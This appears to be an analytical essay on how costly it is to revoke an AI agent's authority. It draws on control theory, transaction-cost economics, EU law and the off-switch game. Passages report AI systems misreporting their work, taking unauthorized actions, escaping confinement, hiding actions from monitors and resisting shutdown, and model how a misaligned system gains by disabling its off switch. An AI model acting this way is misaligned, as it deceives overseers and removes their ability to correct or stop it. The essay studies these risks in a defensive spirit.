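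In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Now the pollution is obvious, but the design and use of cars are hard to change. Collingridge argues that technologies become entrenched as they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. At Marlow, the warehouse has similarly come to rely on the agent for delivery checks, and vendors email the agent to arrange payment dates.

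People also become attached to the arrangement. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that revisits the dilemma, describes groups that form around a technology, have an interest in keeping it, and obstruct attempts to control it. In Marlow's case, the manager who promised savings from the agent has such an interest.

Collingridge's term "control cost" is close to C. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he defined it as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. He listed the signs that a technology will be hard to control: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialized infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

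For the customer, an AI agent has almost none of these features. Marlow could start using one within days and pay a few dollars a month for the model. Collingridge's list therefore implies that agents are easy to give up, but the Pentagon took 220 days to remove Claude, apparently because of the workflows, approvals and habits around it. Some critics say Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society. He replied that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional aspects, and those aspects are a better guide than his list to how hard an AI agent is to give up.

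Williamson explains how the same thing happens in a purchase. Many suppliers compete for a customer at first. The customer and the chosen supplier then invest in what he calls specific assets, which would be worth less in any other relationship. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, dealing between a few parties has replaced the open competition.

UBS's *Oliver Williamson* gives an example from the economist Oliver Hart. Many power companies could build a plant beside a particular coal mine. Once one does, the others are no longer candidates, and the plant would have to pay to ship in coal from anywhere else.

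A specific asset can also be knowledge that people pick up during the contract. Marlow's staff added 30 sentences to the agent's instructions, one after each mistake, and learned which of its answers to doubt. They became dependent on the supplier without deciding to, and the value of that knowledge doesn't appear on any invoice.

The coal mine and the power plant depend on each other, but Marlow's supplier has many other customers and would lose little if Marlow left. If moving to a rival would cost Marlow $10,000, the supplier could charge almost that much extra in total before Marlow would gain by leaving. A public price list gives Marlow some protection, because a supplier that raises its listed prices to exploit old customers also deters new ones.

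Williamson counts more than 800 empirical tests of his theory by 2006 and says they broadly support it. He is judging his own work, and the tests are too old to show how well the theory fits contracts for AI agents. But the mechanism depends only on customers learning things they can't take elsewhere, and they clearly do.

Revoking authority can become harder suddenly, as it did at Marlow when the clerk moved to sales. A company that wants to keep revocation easy should therefore pay particular attention to staffing decisions, even though they may not seem related to AI.

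### What may bring the cost down

Better rival models shorten the time a customer has to manage without good service, and OpenRouter's usage records show that such models arrive quickly. But better models also encourage organizations to delegate more, so they lose more when they stop delegating. It is unclear which effect is larger.

Common interfaces save much of the programming when a customer changes suppliers. They would save more work if they also covered stored context, such as an agent's notes on vendors.

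Automated migration could reduce some of the work that remains. A coding agent might rewrite Marlow's connections to its accounts system, adapt the 30 sentences and run last month's 1,200 invoices through the new model overnight. Someone would still have to judge the disputed results, and the bank would still have to approve the new supplier. At the Pentagon, such an agent might have helped rebuild Maven's workflows faster, but it probably would not have sped up the security reviews. Marlow would also need a different agent from the one under suspicion, since it would have little reason to trust that one to arrange its own replacement.

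All three mainly make it easier to replace one AI system with another. They help much less when an organization wants people to do the work again, for example because every available model has the same fault.

### What an organization can pay for in advance

Preparing for revocation is a kind of insurance. Suppose a precaution costs the distributor $300,000 a year and reduces C + B from $10m to $4m. The precaution pays for itself if the chance of having to revoke in a given year is above 5%. It also lowers the threshold from 20% to 8%, so the distributor would stop some harmful agents that it would otherwise leave running.

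Collingridge advised people to prefer what he called corrigible decisions, in which mistakes can be found quickly and corrected at little expense. He acknowledged that this flexibility usually costs a lot. Croy objects that nobody can estimate the cost while a technology is new, so the advice doesn't tell anyone how much flexibility to aim for. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial.

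This is a fair objection to the 5% figure, which has to be based on some evidence. But people are rarely completely ignorant. Croy points out that they could predict the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the car in 1908. Companies have decades of experience with stolen keys, failed updates and suppliers that close, all of which can force a revocation. Croy's recommendation is more modest than Collingridge's. He advises people who are developing several alternatives to make sure that some of them are easy to correct.

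The threshold is a ratio, so halving C + B lowers it as much as doubling the loss that revoking avoids. The table lists six remedies, the main term each one changes, and each one's drawback.

| Remedy | Main effect | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Raises L, because fewer forgotten keys keep working | A renewal service that has to be reliable |
| Keeping the previous version | Lowers C | Computing power, and the older version's faults |
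| A second supplier in live use | Lowers C | A second set of instructions, tests and approvals |
| Rehearsed exits | Lowers C | Staff time and some disrupted work |
| Retained manual capacity | Lowers B | Wages |
| Widening authority in stages | Limits B while people learn about p | Savings that arrive later |

Good indirect evidence supports using short-lived credentials. Most of the leaked keys that GitGuardian retested still worked years later, whereas the certificates that Let's Encrypt had listed for revocation but never revoked soon expired on their own. But an agent that runs continuously with one-hour tokens has to renew them more than 8,000 times a year, and if the renewal service fails, agents that are working properly stop too.

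Keeping the previous version has the clearest record of success. It worked for OpenAI in April 2025 and for customers who lost Fable 5, though in both cases people had used the older version within the past week or so. After a year, Marlow's instructions would suit the newer model, and perhaps nobody would have tested them on the old one. Going back to the older version also doesn't help if both versions share a fault or if the supplier is lost. Unless a customer runs an open-weight model itself, its supplier can withdraw the old version.

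Marlow could send one invoice in ten, or six a day, to a second supplier's model. Regular use would confirm that the keys work, keep the bank's approval current and let staff learn which mistakes the second model makes, none of which an unused contract would do. But Marlow would have to write instructions that suit both models, or maintain two sets. Williamson notes that a buyer can have a product redesigned to need fewer specific assets if the buyer accepts worse performance. General instructions that any model can follow are an example. Marlow would also have another access key to cancel in an emergency.

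The Pentagon's reliance on one model shows the trouble with a single supplier, but not how well two would have worked. Cursor seemed prepared to lose access to OpenAI's models but never did, and Windsurf couldn't get enough Claude capacity from other hosts. A supplier that handles six invoices a day for Marlow can surely handle 60. But a supplier might not be able to keep up if a distributor suddenly sends it ten times as much work on a day when the distributor's competitors are doing the same.

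A rehearsal lets an organization measure C before it needs the figure. It can also reveal dependencies that nobody wrote down, such as the warehouse's delivery checks. It might make a day's invoices late. But staff can get through one day by working late and postponing difficult cases, so a short rehearsal may make a six-week absence look easier than it would be.

Marlow could keep some manual capacity by having its former clerk process six invoices a day by hand. At six minutes each, that takes 36 minutes a day, or 150 hours in a working year. At an invented wage of $30 an hour, this would cost $4,500, about twenty times Marlow's yearly bill for the model at the higher price. We don't know whether doing a tenth of the work is enough to keep a skill, and we can't infer it from the colonoscopy studies, because those doctors still performed every examination themselves.

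Practice also doesn't help if the work has grown beyond what one clerk can handle. Where mistakes are serious, however, manual work may be more affordable than it looks. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring makes it more expensive to delegate high-consequence tasks to AI, possibly more expensive than having people do them.

Marlow widened its agent's authority in stages, but the last stage removed both the payment cap and the clerk within a short time. As a result, Marlow couldn't see how the agent handled large payments while it could still easily take that work back. It could have dropped the cap first and kept the clerk for another six months, at the cost of her wages.

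The evidence that introducing AI systems in stages reveals their faults is mixed. Waymo's gradual approach to self-driving cars worked out better than Cruise's, but an update that made ChatGPT flatter users did well in a small trial before its full release. Genus and Stirling trace Collingridge's preference for small steps to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who also wanted the people a decision affects to take part in each adjustment. Marlow's vendors would probably be the first to notice odd payments, so asking them before each new stage would take little effort and might be more informative than the agent's test results.

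### What EU law requires

The European Union has made some of these precautions compulsory for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied since 17 January 2025. Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), an unofficial copy of the relevant article with its recitals, sets out what firms must do when an outside technology service supports a critical or important function:

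- They must have an exit strategy that allows for the supplier's failure, worsening service and the end of the contract.
- They must be able to leave without disrupting their business, breaching regulatory requirements or harming the service to clients.
- They must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically.
- They must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house.

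DORA defines technology services broadly, as digital and data services provided through information systems on an ongoing basis. This appears to include a model that a bank uses through a supplier's servers. The exit duty depends on what the service is used for, so it would probably cover an agent that approves a bank's payments but not one that summarizes its meetings. Firms must also keep a register of all their contracts for technology services, which should make it faster to find what depends on a particular supplier.

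In terms of the decision rule, DORA obliges firms to spend money now to lower C and B later. Under DORA, financial firms also remain fully responsible for their legal obligations when they use an outside service, which discourages managers from treating a supplier's failure as somebody else's loss. But a firm can meet much of this duty with paperwork alone. The requirement to test is the most valuable part, because a plan to bring work back in-house is worth little if the people who did it have left.

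DORA doesn't apply to a plumbing company. If Marlow were in the EU, it would have to look to the Data Act, which gives customers of "data processing services" a right to switch. The official text on EUR-Lex requires their contracts to include these terms:

| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| Notice before the switch begins | No more than two months |
| Transition to the new provider | No more than 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible |
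| Time to retrieve data afterwards | At least 30 days |

The provider must keep the service running during the transition, give reasonable help, and support the customer's exit strategy. Customers may extend the transition once. An ordinary switch could therefore take about three months and a difficult one nine months, which is longer than the Pentagon needed to remove Claude.

These rules are already in force. *Application of the Data Act*, from the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT, dates most of the Act's duties from 12 September 2025. *Switching charge*, from its German counterpart, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that providers may still charge for switching, but only for costs directly linked to it. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all. Penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early are separate from switching charges, and providers must disclose them before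 the customer signs.

The switching rules are less certain to cover AI models. *Regulating Data* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) says that in practice the term "data processing services" covers cloud services and similar offerings. An agent that runs on its supplier's servers and stores the customer's data there looks similar, so it may qualify, but Marlow would need legal advice before relying on that.

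Even if it does qualify, the Act mostly helps with fees, data and interfaces. Providers of software services must offer open interfaces free of charge to make switching easier, but they don't have to hand over trade secrets or anything protected by intellectual property rights, which might include a model the supplier has adapted for the customer. The Act also can't make the staff's knowledge of the old model apply to a new one. And it helps customers who choose to leave, whereas Windsurf's supplier cut it off.

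A little-noticed duty requires providers, where relevant, to tell customers which services are highly complex or costly to leave. Collingridge thought people learn such things too late. A warning before the contract begins could help, because it would let a buyer consider the cost of leaving before depending on the service, while several suppliers are still competing.

The switching rules may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting older contracts from most of the rules if they are for custom-made services or with smaller providers. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus Proposal*, the reason for exempting custom-made services is that bringing individually negotiated contracts into line could require costly renegotiation. Two European Parliament committees want to delete both exemptions because they fear that customers would stay locked in for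 years and that providers would relabel standard products as custom-made. The proposal would also expressly allow proportionate penalties for early termination, which could make such penalties easier to enforce, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). European industry groups don't expect that before early 2027.

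The committees seem to have the better argument on custom-made services. Renegotiating those contracts would be expensive, but a service built around one customer is likely to involve the assets that are hardest to reuse elsewhere. The exemption would therefore remove help from many of the customers who find it hardest to leave.

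## Would revocability protect against a misaligned system that works well?

Rules that make it easier to leave a supplier only help customers who want to leave. Marlow wanted to stop its agent because the agent was paying vendors twice. Suppose the agent had instead handled every invoice correctly for three years, while having aims that neither its developer nor Marlow intended. That agent would be misaligned, but Marlow would see no reason to revoke its authority and would probably give it more.

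The worry about systems like this rests on four premises:

1. An AI system can do its work well and still have aims that nobody intended.
2. It gains by being useful, because people let useful systems keep their authority and then extend it.
3. People revoke authority mostly after they see a fault.
4. Revocation becomes more expensive as people come to depend on the system.

If all four hold, people may first notice the harm when stopping the system has become too disruptive or impossible. Good service would make a manager think harm less likely, and as she grew more dependent on the system, harm would have to seem more likely before she revoked its authority.

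### How well the premises hold

Developers have already seen skilled models behave in ways they didn't intend. OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra to handle long, difficult jobs with little supervision, then shelved it in September 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes proceeded with a project without asking permission and misreported what it had done. It had also become less likely to reduce its effort when a task got hard. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

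So a model can get better at its work while getting worse at staying within its authority. This doesn't show that Astra had a lasting aim of its own, since training may have rewarded reports that looked good. That would be reward hacking, where a model scores well without achieving what its developers wanted.

A system that deliberately behaved well until it had more authority would need to know when people were testing it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this kind of awareness among the preconditions for dangerous power-seeking. But a system with hidden faults can gain authority without planning to. Suppose 100 companies each use a different agent. Ten agents have faults that show within a month, ten have faults that stay hidden, and 80 are sound. The companies remove the agents with visible faults and extend the authority of the other 90, including the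 ten with hidden faults.

People withdraw AI systems for visible faults, but also for other reasons. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update, which had done well in tests, after its flattery became obvious, but the Pentagon dropped Claude over contract terms, and developers routinely retire old models. Retirement gives some accidental protection, because a system that would misbehave only after three years may be retired before then. The protection is weak if the developer trains the next model in much the same way, because the new model could have the same hidden fault and would take over the old one's access.

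The premise about growing dependence has the best support, although an organization can limit its dependence by keeping a practiced fallback.

### Why a well-meaning system would accept an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, set out a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether the human would benefit from it. It has three options:

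- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then allows the action or presses the off switch, which is also worth 0.

The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, and the human knows whether the action is good.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). If the robot leaves the switch to the human, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, which yields 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), so the robot does best by deferring.

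The robot would defer even if the action looked promising. With a 0.8 probability of +10, acting at once would yield 4 on average, while deferring would yield 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to defer as the value of deferring minus the value of its best alternative, which is 6 − 0 = 6 in the first example and 8 − 4 = 4 in the second. They prove that with a rational human this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. Deferring helps because it lets the robot use knowledge that only the human has.

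In the paper's game, the human loses nothing by pressing the switch. An extension that is not in the paper gives the human something to lose by pressing it, which brings the game closer to Marlow's situation.

| Cost of pressing | What the human does about a bad action | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops it | 6 | −2 |
| 5 | Stops it | 4 | −2 |
| 25 | Allows it | −2 | −2 |

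If pressing the switch would lose her 5, she still presses it to stop a bad action that would lose her 20. Deferring then yields 4 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5). If pressing it would lose her 25, she never presses it, and deferring yields −2, the same as if the robot had no off switch. The switch still works, but it no longer protects her once pressing it would lose her more than 20. If that loss comes from going without the robot's work, the robot can't spare her by switching itself off, since she would lose the work anyway.

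### When the human is misinformed or the system is certain

The argument for deferring depends on the human's judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In the more promising version of the game, suppose the human misjudges a fraction *e* of good actions and the same fraction of bad ones. Deferring is then worth 8 − 12*e*. If she is wrong more than a third of the time, this falls below 4, the value of acting without her approval, so a robot that cares only about her interests does better by bypassing her.

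She may also be wrong because she has bad information. If she believes every action is good, she never presses the switch, and deferring yields −2 at the original odds. A model that misreports its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests, could leave her in this position.

A robot that is certain what its human overseer wants does better by acting than by deferring to her if she makes even occasional mistakes. If it is sure the action is worth +10 and expects her to stop it by mistake 5% of the time, deferring yields an average of 9.5 and acting yields 10. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result: when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

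Developers could try to build systems with more of this uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Similarly, Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent and making sure the model stayed within its authority.

The more serious problem is that the game assumes the robot wants what is best for the human. A misaligned system has other aims. Suppose acting at once is worth 10 to the system, whatever the effect on her. Deferring to an informed human is then worth only 6, because she stops the action 40% of the time. The system could gain the missing 4 by disabling the switch. It would gain just as much if she couldn't tell when the action was bad, or if pressing the switch left her 25 worse off. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in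 tests, but a system that people can't do without could leave the switch connected, because they wouldn't press it.

### When every customer has to leave at once

Marlow might be able to move its invoices to a rival's model for $10,000, assuming other customers stay where they are. But if researchers discovered a hidden fault in Marlow's current model, all of that model's customers would have the same reason to leave on the same day.

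Suppose three suppliers each handle 100 units of work and have room for 20 more. If one supplier's model has to be withdrawn, the other two can take only 40 of its 100 units. Suppose also that 1,000 companies used that model, and that 400 of them switch at a cost of $10,000 each while the other 600 lose six weeks of service at a cost of $200,000 each. The total cost is $124 million, whereas multiplying Marlow's estimate by 1,000 would give $10 million. All these figures are invented. Replacement staff would be no easier to find at short notice, because every company would be trying to hire clerks at once.

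Customers who leave early get the spare capacity, so a rumor about a fault could start a rush, like a run on a bank. A government that wanted everyone to stop would instead have a reason to delay. It would face the whole $124m and might wait for very strong evidence, which it wouldn't have if the fault were hidden. If the fault came from a training method that all three developers use, customers would have no safe supplier to move to.

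The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 are a poor guide to what would happen if all of a system's customers had to stop using it at once after coming to rely on it. Claude Fable 5's customers all lost access at the same time, but they had barely begun to rely on it. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, Anthropic's other customers weren't all trying to switch too.

### Two pessimistic arguments

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith assigns a probability to each premise of his argument. He argues that it will become possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems, that some misaligned ones will seek power because it helps them achieve their aims, and that they could together gain enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He puts less weight than some writers on a very sudden jump in capabilities or on one actor dominating the world.

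Delegation makes this argument easier to picture, because an agent with Marlow's bank key doesn't have to steal one. Carlsmith is concerned with the combined power of many systems, so revoking one system's authority might change little.

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that existing incentives could gradually reduce people's influence over the economy, the state and other systems they rely on, even if no AI system is hostile. Marlow could switch off its agent, but it would then have to pay a clerk, an expense its competitors don't have. If every company reasons this way, none will revoke its agent, even though each could. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar scenario, in which AI displaces human workers until many can't afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to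 come from managing how society adopts AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. A long interruption would give people time to rebuild fallbacks.

Carlsmith's argument depends more on behavior nobody has yet observed than Kulveit and colleagues' does, because it requires systems that pursue power skillfully and at scale. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe is already visible in small ways, such as companies not replacing staff whose work an agent has taken over. But an unfilled accounts clerk position is a much smaller change than the loss of human influence over the state, and voters and governments could intervene at many points before that happened.

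### Partial evidence, rival systems and slower delegation

An optimist can reply that hiding a fault perfectly is difficult. If an agent slipped once in 100,000 tasks and its customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would slip ten times a day. Marlow, with 60 invoices a day, would see a slip about once every six and a half years and probably take it for an ordinary error. The developer has a much better chance of seeing a pattern if it can examine its customers' data and knows what to look for.

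Developers can easily miss misalignment, as Anthropic's experience shows. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, because of a mistake in another company's test environment. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present"; the evidence came from the misbehavior itself. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at this behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

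AI systems can also check one another at any hour, including when human staff are off duty. OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape confinement, which OpenAI then fixed. The agents also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. This is a reason for caution about AI monitors, since a monitor that can exchange messages with the agent it watches might help it. A monitor from a different developer would be less likely to share the agent's faults.

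Even a monitor that reports accurately can't report actions hidden from it. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified the fixes.

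People can also slow the growth of AI systems' authority. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones, and Dario Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. A delay helps if researchers use it to look for signs of misalignment that are present even when the model behaves well, for example by examining its internal activity. If they only watch the model do its ordinary work, a longer delay won't help them detect a misaligned system that behaves well under observation.

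### What developers gave up in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training for safety reasons during 2026.

| Announced | What the developer did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and signs that the coming Astra model might be critically good at hacking |
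| 31 August | Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks | Claude's unauthorized actions during tests |
| 25 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, 11 days after the incident | A model in training reached the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Deceptive and unauthorized behavior in its own tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new advanced models | No incident, according to Amodei |

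These decisions slowed other work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams while product teams stopped developing new features.

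The new monitoring seems to have helped. OpenAI took about nine days to trace July's attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, but on 20 September its monitors raised the alarm 15 minutes after a model in training got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI then took about two and a half hours more to stop the run, although under the rules it published in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a serious security violation within 30 minutes. A monitor can be built to catch a model reaching the internet, but a model with a hidden aim may not do anything forbidden for years.

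GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the optimists, because OpenAI found its faults before any customer used it. But those faults showed up in tests, and a hidden aim might not have.

Anthropic's November delay is an exception to the pattern of acting after an incident. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is using the time to improve alignment and protect its model weights from theft, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors may have disagreed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

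Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have begun. It also notes that the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and that new versions of Fable and Mythos came out on 9 November. The objection is fair. But a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something.

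None of these pauses took away a model that customers already relied on. The developers could absorb most of the disruption themselves, and no customer had to find staff to do the model's work. Their restraint with unreleased models is therefore weak evidence that they would withdraw a model after years of heavy use.

In February 2026, Anthropic had also dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some training that summer. But a voluntary pause depends on what the company's leaders believe at the time, and a misaligned system that works well would give them little reason to worry.

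Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt to AI development but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Amodei would learn that he was wrong. Outside evaluators working inside the company might notice what its staff had missed. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz says the access has so far fallen short, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.
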